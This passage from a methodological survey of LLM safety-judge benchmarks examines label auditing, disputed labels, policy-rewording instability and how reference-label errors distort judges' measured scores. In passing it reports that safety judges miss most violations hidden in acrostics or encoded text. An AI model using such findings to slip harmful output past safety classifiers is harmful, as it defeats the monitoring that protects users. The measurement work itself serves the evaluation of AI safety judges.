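Under these assumptions, C-SafeQA's inspection rates are almost ideal for estimating label error. But inspecting every disagreement would leave just over half as many errors in the labels, with only a slightly wider margin of error on the estimate. That plan seems better for a benchmark whose labels other people will use, as long as a few thousand inspections still go to the unanimous tier.

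Sending experts only to the disagreements would be a mistake, because the team could not tell from the audit how many unanimous labels are wrong. In the example, inspecting every label in the two lower tiers would take 5,649 inspections and leave 640 errors, all in the unanimous tier. If 10% of the unanimous labels were wrong instead of 2%, 3,200 errors would remain, but the audit results would be the same. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) avoids this gap by including stretches of audio on which the model and the existing labels agree.

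Neyman allocation also requires error rates that nobody knows before the audit. A team can estimate them with a small pilot, but ten inspections in a tier with a 2% error rate will find no errors 82% of the time, and the team might then conclude that the tier needs no further inspection. Choi and colleagues reduce this risk by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot result. They also keep the pilot separate in the final calculation, because simply pooling it with later inspections can bias the estimate. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work by Cai and Rafi showing that a small pilot can make the estimated Neyman plan less efficient than a balanced one.

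Even a perfect allocation often brings only a modest gain. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), sampling two groups at different rates cut the human budget by up to 12.9% compared with a uniform rate. The saving was largest when a model predicted human ratings very well in one group and poorly in the other. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports a more favourable case, in which human outcomes did not vary at all in the five lowest-scoring groups of one dataset, so labels could be moved to other groups without loss. This could be confirmed only once all the human outcomes were available.

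A team may instead decide in advance how much error it will accept. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) presents a method that keeps a model's labels where the model is confident and sends the rest to experts. It uses a small expert-labelled sample to set the cut-off so that, with high probability, the share of wrong labels stays below a chosen limit. Meeting that limit can take a lot of expert work. In the invented example, experts would have to inspect about 18,800 responses, half the benchmark, to reduce residual error to 1%, because 2% of the unanimous labels are wrong and the tiers give no further information about which ones.

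### Direct and model-assisted audits compared

Choi and colleagues tested partial audits on questions with known answers. They used 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which also includes images. Each model answered the questions and stated how confident it was. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group against the known answers, and estimated the model's accuracy from these samples. They repeated each simulated audit 5,000 times.

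Stated confidence sorts the items here, as agreement between reference judges does in C-SafeQA, and it doesn't need to be accurate for this purpose. All eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, one of them by 59.6 points, but the weighted estimates still had almost no bias.

The main audit simulation estimated the accuracy of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, which was 80.54%. With 200 human labels, dividing them equally among the confidence groups gave a typical error (root mean square) of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points, and Neyman allocation with the true error rates reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41. Equal division had the largest error because most answers were in a few large groups, but many of the labels went to small ones.

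The paper also gives a guarantee, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that requires no assumption about the error rates. It held in the simulations but was very conservative. With 200 proportionally allocated labels, it guarantees only that the estimate will miss by five points or more in at most 74% of audits, while a typical error of 2.46 points implies that about 4% will miss by that much.

A team could also use its human labels to calibrate a second model and let that model check the remaining items. The humans establish how often the checking model accepts correct answers ($s$) and incorrect ones ($\alpha$), and these rates are then used to correct its overall count. If the true share of correct answers is $\theta$ and the checking model's own judgments cost nothing, the number of human labels for a direct audit, divided by the number for calibration at the same precision, is

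$$
\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-\alpha)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right]^2} .
$$

A value above 1 means the checking model saves human work. Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's MMLU-Pro answers, which gave 56 pairings and 413,562 usable judgments. Only six pairings exceeded 1. The best was GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.45. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but the value was 0.25, so calibrating Sonnet would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. No pairing exceeded 1 on MMMU-Pro.

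Even in the six favourable cases, the checking model's fees could cancel the saving. Model-assisted auditing became cheaper only when a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pairing. The comparison leaves out the cost of finding enough correct and incorrect answers for calibration, which favours the checking model.

These were multiple-choice questions, so the numbers do not transfer directly to safety labels. But the formula suggests that model-assisted auditing will work poorly in a unanimous tier. Suppose that 2% of the labels there are wrong, and a checking model accepts 99% of the right ones and catches 70% of the wrong ones. Even with a model this accurate, $\eta$ is about 0.82, so calibration would take about 20% more expert labels than a direct audit. When errors are this rare, even a few false alarms add a lot of uncertainty.

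Asking the same model repeatedly does not solve the problem either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) collected ten judgments per item from seven models. On the balanced part of their benchmark, the ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They note that when a random sample of human labels is available and the aim is only to estimate an overall rate, methods based on that sample need fewer assumptions than a statistical model of the errors.

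### Blinding and expert error

All these calculations treat the expert's label as correct. Blinding supports that assumption by hiding both the other experts' answers and the existing label. Agreement between experts who cannot see one another's answers is evidence that the policy leads different readers to the same label. Otherwise, agreement may partly reflect deference to the first answer or to a senior colleague. Hiding the existing label prevents experts from simply accepting the models' output.

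The second precaution is especially important for estimating residual error. Suppose that seeing three matching votes for "safe" leads experts in the invented example to let half of the wrong labels pass. They would overturn 64 unanimous labels instead of 128. The team would estimate an error rate of 1% and expect 256 errors among the uninspected labels, when there were 512. More inspections under the same conditions would make the team more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

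The order of the items or the design of the labelling screen may also reveal the tier. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings*, the annotator saw neither the model's output nor the transcript, and the clips were in random order to hide which group each came from. The experts in *DepthBenchCAD* knew neither the automated label nor which system had produced the design. In *SynthAVE*, the first annotator saw the majority label and the second did not, but both belonged to the research team and the study did not test the effect of blinding.

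Blinding cannot help when experts and models independently make the same mistake. If both read a vague rule too narrowly, the experts will confirm the models' wrong labels and the audit will underestimate the error. Blinding also doesn't prevent ordinary expert mistakes, which have the largest effect where true errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from content moderation in which one item in 1,000 breaks the policy. If the labeller wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the flagged items are false detections.

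The same thing can happen in the unanimous tier. Suppose experts catch 90% of the wrong labels there but also overturn 1% of the right ones. With a true error rate of 2%, they would overturn 2.8% of the labels they inspect. With a true rate of 0.2%, they would overturn about 1.2%, six times the true rate. Because the experts' labels replace the models' labels, the experts' mistakes also enter the benchmark. In the 2% case, the experts would correct about 115 of the 6,402 inspected labels and make about 63 correct labels wrong. The residual-error formula leaves out both these new errors and the 13 that the experts missed.

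Choi and colleagues show that a larger audit cannot remove this bias. An auditor who knows the experts' own error rates can correct for them, though this widens the margin of error. If those rates are unknown, one expert label per response is generally not enough to determine the true error rate, however many responses the experts read. Repeated or adjudicated labels, such as the three that C-SafeQA's experts give each response they inspect, can provide the missing information.

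## Records of disagreement: disputed labels and policies with two readings

When several experts label the same response, comparing their labels can reveal individual mistakes, but also responses on which careful readers will never agree. A benchmark team can still label such a response "safe" or "unsafe", give it a third label, label it once for each reading of the policy, or publish the raters' votes. This choice can change the measured results considerably, even if nobody made a mistake.

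### Three sources of doubt

Suppose a policy forbids instructions for entering a home without permission, and reviewers disagree about three replies to the question about the neighbour's front door. The first is encoded text that decodes to mostly gibberish and a few words about locks. The second explains in general terms why cheap locks open easily, without telling the user what to do. The third is a polite refusal.

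Nobody can tell what the encoded reply communicates. The reply about cheap locks is clear, but the policy leaves open whether a general explanation counts as instructions. The refusal breaks no rule under any reading of the policy, so a reviewer who calls it unsafe has made a mistake, perhaps by reacting to the question rather than the reply.

Adding reviewers reduces errors from individual mistakes. If each reviewer independently mislabels 5% of responses, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 0.7% of them and a majority vote of five on about 0.1%. But extra reviewers cannot settle what an unclear policy means. If half of all qualified readers think that a general explanation counts as instructions, a panel of 5 or 21 is equally likely to return either answer. Someone has to amend the rule, as Oesterling and colleagues also recommend for ambiguous wording.

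When a response is unclear, a decoding program or a subject expert may establish what it means, but gibberish has no meaning to find. A convention can also settle how to label a response. For example, Yang and colleagues count the three empty responses in C-SafeQA as safe because they give no harmful help.

### Agreeing that a response is ambiguous

Reviewers can resolve every disagreement and still not reach a clear label. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) checked automated judges of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Two of the paper's authors independently sorted 240 responses into three categories: safe, harmful, and ambiguous or partially compliant. They agreed on 193 responses (80.4%, Cohen's kappa 0.70), then reconciled the other 47.

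The final labels were 74 safe, 58 harmful and 108 ambiguous. The raters had disagreed on only 47 responses, so they must have independently agreed that at least 61 of the 108 were ambiguous. Further review resolved every disagreement, but a judge that answers only safe or unsafe could match just the 132 labels that were safe or harmful.

Ambiguous responses are probably much less common in ordinary test data. Park and colleagues oversampled responses on which the automated judges disagreed, so the 45% in this audit is not an estimate for jailbreak responses in general. In describing the audit, they do not say whether the raters could see the judges' labels.

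The share of the audit's sample that is harmful depends heavily on how ambiguous cases are treated. It is 24% if they count as not harmful, 69% if they count as harmful, and 44% if they are left out. On the 132 clear responses, GPT-4o matched the raters 103 times, Llama Guard 102 times and the HarmBench judge 88 times. Even GPT-4o differed from the raters on more than a fifth of these responses, although the sample was chosen for disagreement, which makes every judge look worse.

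The category also combines doubt about what the policy allows with doubt about what a response means. A response that gives half of what the user asked for may be clear, leaving doubt only about how much help the policy allows. A more detailed rule could settle many such cases, but it would not help with a response whose meaning is unclear.

### The disputed responses in C-SafeQA

In C-SafeQA, 465 responses (1.2%) are labeled "disputed". Yang and colleagues use the label when a response is ambiguous, when annotators cannot reach a stable decision, or when they cannot consistently decide whether a transformed text crosses the policy's boundary. The release does not record which of these reasons applies. The label also does not always mean that experts disagreed, because the reference judges and Opus-4.8 could assign it too. Their label is final for any response that no expert inspected.

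None of the 465 disputed cases is a response to a base prompt, and 365 of them fall under two of the 21 transformations, Encoding/Decoding and Encoded Output. In the first, the prompt contains an encoded statement that the model must decode before doing the task. In the second, the model must encode its answer.

The policy is probably not the main source of doubt. Its rule on reproducing harmful content covers both translation and encoding, yet none of the 1,076 responses to translation prompts is disputed. The disputes may arise because encoded text can be garbled, incomplete or wrongly decoded, so readers may be unable to tell what it means. If so, Yang and colleagues could resolve some of the 365 cases by decoding them with software. They do not report the reasons for the disputes, so this explanation is a guess.

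C-SafeQA leaves disputed responses out when it calculates unsafe rates. With $S$ safe, $U$ unsafe and $D$ disputed responses, the published rate is $U/(S+U)$. If every disputed response had a correct binary label, the rate over all responses would lie between

$$
\frac{U}{S+U+D} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{U+D}{S+U+D}.
$$

The lower limit counts all disputed responses as safe, and the upper limit counts them all as unsafe.

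| Responses | Safe | Unsafe | Disputed | Rate without disputed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All of C-SafeQA | 30,116 | 7,079 | 465 | 19.0% | 18.8% | 20.0% |
| Encoding/Decoding | 607 | 319 | 150 | 34.4% | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Encoded Output | 1,750 | 187 | 215 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% |

The disputed cases barely affect the overall unsafe rate, but they greatly affect the rates for the two encoding transformations. Encoding/Decoding has the fifth-highest unsafe rate of the 21 transformations and would rank fourth if all its disputed responses were unsafe. Encoded Output has the third-lowest rate, but it has more disputed responses than unsafe ones. If all the disputed ones were unsafe, it would rise ten places, passing translation and nested fictional scenes, among others.

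Leaving out the disputed responses gives the same rate as assuming that they split between safe and unsafe in the same proportions as the settled ones. Under that assumption, about 52 of the 150 disputed Encoding/Decoding responses would be unsafe, as would about 21 of the 215 for Encoded Output. There is no particular reason to expect this split, because the disputed responses are the ones readers found hardest to classify.

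The exclusion affects the judges' scores in the same way. YuFeng-XGuard's published recall on the transformed prompts is 63.5%. If all 465 disputed responses were unsafe, its recall would be between 59.6% (if it had missed them all) and 65.8% (if it had flagged them all). That range is fairly narrow, but it can be very wide for a single transformation. For example, if a hypothetical judge found half of the 187 unsafe responses under Encoded Output and the 215 disputed responses were also unsafe, its recall could be anywhere from 23% to 77%.

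Readers can narrow these ranges because the C-SafeQA release keeps the disputed responses and all seven judges' outputs on them. If a judge flagged 100 of the 215, for example, readers could find its recall under each assumption by counting.

### When the judge is unsure or unreadable

When a reference label is disputed, the benchmark has no settled answer for that response, so its designers can reasonably leave the response out. A disputed verdict from a judge means that the judge did not give a definite verdict, even though the correct label may be obvious. Leaving a response out for that reason would ignore the judge's failure to answer a question that has an answer.

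C-SafeQA therefore reports two sets of scores for Qwen3Guard. Counting its disputed verdicts as unsafe instead of safe raises recall from 45.40% to 60.17% and the false positive rate from 6.81% to 14.93%. These differences imply that Qwen3Guard gave a disputed verdict on about 1,040 of the 7,040 unsafe responses and about 2,270 of the 28,003 safe ones.

Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "disputed", is informative. About 11% of the responses that Qwen3Guard labeled safe are unsafe according to the reference, compared with 31% of those it labeled disputed and 63% of those it labeled unsafe. Counting disputed responses as either safe or unsafe discards this ordering.

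An operator could instead send the disputed verdicts to human reviewers. If the reviewers always reached the reference label, the combined system would keep the higher recall of 60.17% and the lower false positive rate of 6.81%. Its Youden's J would be 0.53, compared with 0.39 or 0.45 for Qwen3Guard alone. Reviewers would have to read roughly one response in eleven, and real reviewers would make some mistakes. Readers can't see this option when a benchmark reports only one binary score for such a judge.

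C-SafeQA drops unreadable outputs, which presents a similar problem. NeMo Guard produced 625 of them, including 594 on responses with a safe or unsafe reference label. Its published rates imply that about 180 of those 594 responses were unsafe. Its recall would be about 25.0% if the unreadable outputs on unsafe responses counted as misses and 27.6% if they counted as detections, compared with the published 25.7%. Its false positive rate would be between 5.6% and 7.0%. The exclusion makes little difference here, but readers have to do the calculation to find that out.

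The treatment of unreadable verdicts made a large difference in another study. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured how often judges change their verdict when someone rewords the policy. They compared verdicts on 245 items under the original policy with verdicts under three rewordings, which gave 735 comparisons. Gemini-3-Flash often returned malformed output, and in 153 of its comparisons the verdict under the reworded policy was unreadable. Dropping these comparisons gave an estimate of 7.6%, after an allowance for ordinary variation between runs. Counting them as changed verdicts gave 26.6%. Weng and colleagues report both numbers, which seems right, because a judge that cannot return a usable verdict has failed at the task even if it understood the response.

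### One behaviour, two labels

When a policy can be read in two ways, a team can record a label for each reading. ASSEBench, a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour, does this for 1,476 records of what an agent did during a task. Each record has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one. The two labels differ for about 10% of ASSEBench, according to Weng and colleagues, who call these items ambiguous.

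Labelling a record under both a strict and a lenient standard gives more information than a single disputed label. If the record is unsafe under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one, an organisation can score judges against the labels for the standard it intends to enforce. It can also check whether the choice of standard changes which judge scores best.

But an item counts as ambiguous here when its two labels differ, and they can differ even if every reader agrees about both. A speed of 55, for example, is illegal under a limit of 50 and legal under a limit of 60. Matching labels do not prove that different readers would agree, and one careless label can make a clear item appear ambiguous. Weng and colleagues also asked annotators to classify items as clear or ambiguous. The annotators' agreement was substantial but well short of perfect (Fleiss' kappa of 0.64).

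### Testing judges on clear and ambiguous items

The stress test that Weng and colleagues built on these labels has three principles. A judge should give the same verdict when the policy's wording changes but its meaning does not. If the policy becomes more lenient, verdicts should move from unsafe to safe. Any remaining instability should occur mainly on ambiguous items.

For the rewording test, a language model rewrote a six-point safety policy for each item. Three kinds of rewrite kept the meaning while changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved six aspects of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it tolerated. About 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. Two other kinds deliberately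 changed the emphasis.

Judges sometimes change their verdict when they receive exactly the same prompt again. The study therefore ran each original prompt three times and subtracted this background rate from the rate of changes under rewording:

$$
\text{excess change rate} = P(\text{change after rewording}) - P(\text{change on an identical rerun}).
$$

The sample contained 300 items from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, another agent benchmark, which has only one label per item. The ASSEBench items were split evenly between clear and ambiguous because ambiguous items are rare in that benchmark, and an ordinary random sample would have included too few. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 items. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.6-sol judged smaller subsets. The study added GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, to test whether scale helps.

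For the leniency test, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy. The strict one treats any sharing of user data as unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that recipient. The lenient one treats sharing as unsafe only if there is significant harm or clear evidence that the user did not authorise it. Each judge applied both versions to 200 ASSEBench items, of which 150 were clear.

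| Judge | Excess changes after rewording: clear | Excess changes after rewording: ambiguous | Changes from strict to lenient: clear | Changes from strict to lenient: ambiguous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

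The rewording figures for Gemini-3-Flash count unreadable outputs as changes. Without them, its rate on clear items is 6.5%.

Rewording the policy affected clear items almost as much as ambiguous ones. The three smaller subsets had only 50 ambiguous items each, so a moderate difference between the two groups could have gone unnoticed. The effect on clear items was statistically significant for all four judges. In one record, an agent republished public-health information from a website, and both human labels are "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled the record safe in all three runs with the original policy and again when the policy's sentence structure was changed. When the policy used synonyms or put its exceptions first, it labeled the record unsafe and cited copyright.

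Of the three rewrites that kept the policy's meaning, moving the exceptions produced the highest excess change rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 9.1% and 6.4% over all their items. A policy's author might regard such a move as mere editing. Which judge is most vulnerable to rewriting also depends on the policy, as GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess change rate under the original policy and the largest under a second one.

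In the leniency test, the judges, including GPT-5.6-sol, changed 516 verdicts, and all but one of the changes went from unsafe to safe. These results look better, but the direction is easy to get right because the strict policy tells judges to answer "unsafe" when in doubt and the lenient one tells them to lean towards "safe".

The number of changes is harder to interpret. On clear items, where the strict and lenient human labels agree, the four judges in the table changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts. These changes are not necessarily mistakes, because Weng and colleagues wrote their own strict and lenient policies, which may be further apart than the two standards behind the human labels. But the changes suggest that a team should not expect a model with a "strict" prompt to reproduce strict human labels. The study's second principle is that verdicts should change in proportion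 to the shift in policy, but the study's summary score measures only the direction of the changes.

Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of the four smaller judges' changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear items after a rewrite that kept the meaning. This measure is less convincing than the excess rates because it does not subtract background variation. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict no more often after such rewrites than on identical reruns, but 31% of its changes counted as unreasonable. The share also depends on how many clear items the sample contains.

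The rewording results give makers of reference labels a reason not to treat disagreement between models as a measure of ambiguity. Two reference judges may differ because the order of the clauses affected one of them. A team could run its reference judges on two equivalent wordings of the policy and send any response whose label changes to an expert. This would identify some unstable labels even in a unanimous tier, but it would miss errors that occur under both wordings. Judges can also depart from a policy by applying a different standard of safety, which rewording alone might not expose.

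### Publishing the votes

A benchmark can publish the share of raters who chose each label instead of a single verdict. CASE-Bench, a safety benchmark, has roughly 21 raters per item, which is enough to make these shares useful. Under a majority vote, an item that 11 of 21 raters call unsafe gets the same label as one that all 21 call unsafe, whereas the published shares would be 52% for the first and 100% for the second.

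They also make it possible to give a judge partial credit, equal to the share of raters who agree with its verdict. Calling the 11-to-10 item safe would then earn 0.48 instead of 0.52, while calling the unanimous item safe would earn 0 instead of 1. If the judge were scored against the majority label, either verdict would lose a full point.

Even 21 raters give only a rough estimate of the share of raters who would call an item unsafe. If 11 of them call it unsafe, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points in either direction, so the wider population of raters could plausibly lean either way. Getting even this precision on every item in C-SafeQA would take 790,860 individual labels.

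A more basic difficulty is that a vote does not record the rater's reason. Ten dissenting raters may have read the policy differently, ignored it in favour of their own views, or misunderstood the response. All of these votes may belong in a measure of public opinion, but a policy-grounded label depends on the rule, and 15 of 21 raters can misread a rule. For policy-grounded labels, vote shares from trained raters who cite the clause they relied on would be much more useful than shares from a general panel.

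### Whether to have a third label

The strongest reason to allow a "disputed" label is that a forced choice can be arbitrary. If reviewers had settled the 150 disputed Encoding/Decoding responses by tossing a coin, even an ideal judge would have disagreed with about 75 of the resulting labels, or 7% of all responses to that transformation. The label also helps a policy team find where disagreement is concentrated, which in C-SafeQA is clearly encoded text, and lets readers calculate how much the disputed cases could change the results.

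The main objection is that systems in use have to handle hard cases. A chatbot operator, for example, must either show a response or withhold it. If a benchmark leaves hard cases out, its scores describe an easier task, much as in *ML-BENCH&GUARD*, which discards items on which fewer than four of five models agree. A team can also be tempted to make its labels look cleaner by marking every awkward response as disputed. Tired reviewers may also mark awkward responses this way.

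A third label also gives raters another boundary to disagree about. In the audit by Park and colleagues, the raters agreed on 80.4% of responses with three categories, and on 88.8% when "safe" and "ambiguous" counted as one. Of their 47 disagreements, 20 were between those two categories, so merging them raises agreement partly by removing a distinction that the raters found difficult.

A third label, "disputed", seems better than an invented answer, provided that the benchmark keeps the disputed responses, reports scores with and without them, and records why each one is disputed. An unclear response may need a decoder or a specialist. An unclear rule needs an amendment or, until then, one label for each reading. If reviewers made mistakes, another independent review should settle the case and replace the "disputed" label.

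A low disputed rate is not evidence that the policy is clear. If all three reference judges vote "safe" on an ambiguous response, C-SafeQA has only a 20% chance of randomly selecting it for expert review. Otherwise, C-SafeQA records the response as safe, with nothing to distinguish it from a plain refusal.

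## Theory and simulation: how wrong reference labels change a judge's measured scores

A wrong reference label can make a judge's correct verdict look like a false alarm or a miss. The effect on the judge's scores depends on how many wrong labels there are of each kind, and on whether the judge and the reference tend to be wrong about the same responses.

### From true error rates to measured ones

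Four quantities describe the simplest case:

- $u$ is the share of responses labelled unsafe that are really safe.
- $v$ is the share of responses labelled safe that are really unsafe.
- $s$ is the judge's true recall.
- $f$ is the judge's true false positive rate.

The derivation assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the true label, the judge's errors are unrelated to the reference's errors. A judge that flags 70% of violations would then flag 70% of those the reference labels correctly and 70% of those it labels wrongly.

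Of the responses labelled unsafe, a share $1-u$ really are unsafe, and the judge flags these at rate $s$. The other responses are safe, and the judge flags them at rate $f$. Its measured recall is therefore

$$
\text{measured recall} = (1-u)\,s + u f .
$$

The same reasoning for the responses labelled safe gives

$$
\text{measured false positive rate} = v s + (1-v)\,f .
$$

A perfect judge has $s = 1$ and $f = 0$, so its measured recall is $1-u$ and its measured false positive rate is $v$.

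Violations wrongly labelled safe raise the measured false positive rate but, under independence, leave measured recall unchanged, so they do not appear in the first formula. Only safe responses wrongly labelled unsafe distort measured recall, and a few of these can distort it greatly when violations are rare. For example, 39 of the 2,152 responses to C-SafeQA's base prompts are labelled unsafe. If the labelling process had wrongly marked 1% of the safe responses as unsafe, about 21 of those 39 labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge would have a measured recall of about 46%.

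### Which rankings survive

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the measured value of Youden's J:

$$
\text{measured } J = (1-u-v)(s-f) .
$$

The factor $1-u-v$ depends only on the labels, so J shrinks by the same proportion for every judge scored on them. Their ranking by J stays the same as long as $u+v$ is below 1. If $u+v$ equals 1, the labels would carry no information about violations and every judge would have a J of 0.

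Collot and colleagues treat the reference labels as correct when they argue for choosing judges by J. The formula extends their argument to labels with independent errors, though comparisons between judges become less precise. If the factor is 0.85, the gap between two judges shrinks by 15%, and a benchmark needs roughly 38% more responses to detect it with the same confidence.

This guarantee does not hold for other measures. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 responses unsafe and 900 safe. Ten of the unsafe labels and 45 of the safe ones are wrong, so $u$ is 10% and $v$ is 5%. The table shows four invented judges' scores against the correct labels, then against the benchmark's labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

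| Judge | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90.0% → 83.0% | 81.4% → 77.2% | 0.57 → 0.42 | 0.70 → 0.60 |
| B | 50.0% → 45.5% | 88.9% → 88.0% | 0.55 → 0.43 | 0.45 → 0.38 |
| C | 49.0% → 46.1% | 75.8% → 75.3% | 0.35 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.25 |
| D | 20.0% → 18.2% | 87.5% → 89.2% | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.18 → 0.15 |

Judge C overtakes B on recall because it raises four times as many false alarms on safe responses, and a false alarm counts as a detection when the response is wrongly labelled unsafe. Judge D overtakes B on accuracy because B flags more of the 45 violations labelled safe, and each one it flags is scored as a false alarm. A falls behind B on F1 because it flags about 40 of those violations, while B flags about 22. The ranking by J does not change.

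F1 is a weak basis for choosing a judge even when every label is right. Collot and colleagues point out that it ignores the safe responses that a judge correctly passes. In their simulations of choosing among three judges, selecting by F1 identified the best judge for ranking models 61.7% of the time, less often than selecting by accuracy or J.

The published scores for C-SafeQA show how wrong labels could affect the ranking of real judges. Qwen3Guard (with its disputed verdicts counted as safe) leads YuFeng-XGuard on accuracy, by 83.59% to 82.74%, but YuFeng-XGuard leads on J. Suppose 10% of the unsafe labels and 4% of the safe labels were wrong, with independent errors. The true accuracies would then be about 85.4% for Qwen3Guard and 85.6% for YuFeng-XGuard, reversing their order. If only 1% of the safe labels were wrong, Qwen3Guard would still be more accurate. YuFeng-XGuard has the higher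 J in both cases.

### YuFeng-XGuard with 2.8% of the labels wrong

Yang and colleagues measured a recall of 63.5% and a false positive rate of 12.4% for YuFeng-XGuard on the responses to transformed prompts. These figures come from 7,040 responses labelled unsafe and 28,003 labelled safe. The label error rates here are invented, with $u$ set to 10% and $v$ to 1%.

There would then be 704 safe responses labelled unsafe and about 280 violations labelled safe. Although only 2.8% of all labels would be wrong, a perfect judge would have a measured recall of only 90%, because most of the wrong labels are in the smaller group, the responses labelled unsafe.

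Solving the two formulas for the true rates gives

$$
s = \text{measured recall} + uJ, \qquad f = \text{measured false positive rate} - vJ,
$$

where $J$ is the measured J divided by $1-u-v$, or 0.511/0.89 = 0.574. Under independence, YuFeng-XGuard's true recall is therefore 69.3% and its true false positive rate is 11.9%. The judge is better than its published scores.

That conclusion can change if the errors are not independent. The table holds the published scores fixed and varies how often the judge repeats the reference's mistakes.

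| Relation between the judge's errors and the reference's | True recall | True false positive rate | True J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The judge repeats none of the reference errors | 71.8% | 11.3% | 0.61 |
| The errors are independent | 69.3% | 11.9% | 0.57 |
| The judge repeats every reference error | 57.0% | 14.7% | 0.42 |

The last row follows from these counts. YuFeng-XGuard flagged about 4,472 of the responses labelled unsafe. If it made every mistake that the reference made, 704 of these were false alarms and 3,768 were real detections. That is 57.0% of the 6,616 real violations in the benchmark (6,336 correctly labelled unsafe and 280 wrongly labelled safe). The 704 hidden false alarms also raise the judge's actual false positive rate.

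Sharing the reference labels' errors raises a judge's measured scores, because the benchmark counts agreement with those labels. When a label is wrong, only the wrong verdict matches it. A judge with independent errors sometimes gives that verdict by chance, but a judge that has learned the same errors as those in the labels gives it regularly and is marked correct each time.

YuFeng-XGuard's published recall would be correct if the judge repeated about 56% of the reference errors of each kind. The published figure is too low if the judge repeated fewer and too high if it repeated more. The published false positive rate would be correct if the judge repeated about 34%. Between about 34% and 56%, the published scores therefore make the judge look worse at finding violations and better at avoiding false alarms than it is.

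Shared errors can also change a ranking by J. Judges with the same true recall of 69.3% and the same true false positive rate of 11.9% could score differently on these labels. Measured J would be 0.48 for a judge that repeated none of the reference errors, 0.51 for one whose errors were independent of them, and 0.66 for one that repeated them all. That range of 0.18 is three times the published gap of 0.06 between YuFeng-XGuard and the next judge, even though only 2.8% of the labels are wrong.

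### How errors come to be shared

A judge's errors can coincide with those of the reference judges even if it does not resemble them, because some responses may be harder to judge than others. Suppose a benchmark contains 500 violations in plain text and 500 in encoded text. The reference labels all the plain ones correctly but misses 20% of the encoded ones. A judge finds 90% of the plain violations and 30% of the encoded ones, and within each group its errors are independent of the reference's.

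The judge's true recall is 60%. But the reference marks only 900 of the violations as unsafe (500 plain and 400 encoded), and the judge finds 450 + 120 = 570 of these, or 63.3%. Its measured recall is too high because the count leaves out some of the hardest violations.

Something similar could happen in C-SafeQA with acrostics, in which the first characters of each line spell out a message. When the prompt asked for an acrostic, the seven tested judges found between 0.67% and 13.81% of the violations. If the reference judges also missed some of these violations, the tested judges' true recall would be lower than it appears. Scoring each transformation separately removes this particular distortion, provided that the errors are unrelated within each one.

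The review *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives a second reason to doubt independence, noting that it is especially hard to assume when the classifier and the reference rely on the same phenomenon or process. Measured accuracy is commonly too low when errors are independent, but it can be too high when they are strongly correlated. This concern seems to apply well to language models judging labels that other language models proposed, although only experiments on judges can show how strong the correlation is.

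### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical statisticians worked on this problem decades before anyone used a language model as a judge. To evaluate a new diagnostic test, researchers compare its results with a reference standard, such as a laboratory culture or a specialist's diagnosis. They call recall "sensitivity". "Specificity" is the share of healthy patients who test negative, which equals one minus the false positive rate.

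Gart and Buck (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, set out an early probabilistic model for comparing the two kinds of test. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) observed that researchers rarely know a patient's true status and usually determine it through one or more imperfect tests. Errors in those tests bias the assessment of the new test, and even its measured sensitivity then depends on the prevalence of the disease. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, noted that researchers often assume their gold standard never errs, although it tends to misclassify a small number of patients.

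Prevalence matters because these papers usually describe a reference by its own sensitivity and specificity. The same reference produces different values of $u$ and $v$ in different populations. If its sensitivity is $a$, its specificity is $b$ and the true prevalence is $\pi$, then

$$
u = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-b)}{\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b)}, \qquad
v = \frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)b} .
$$

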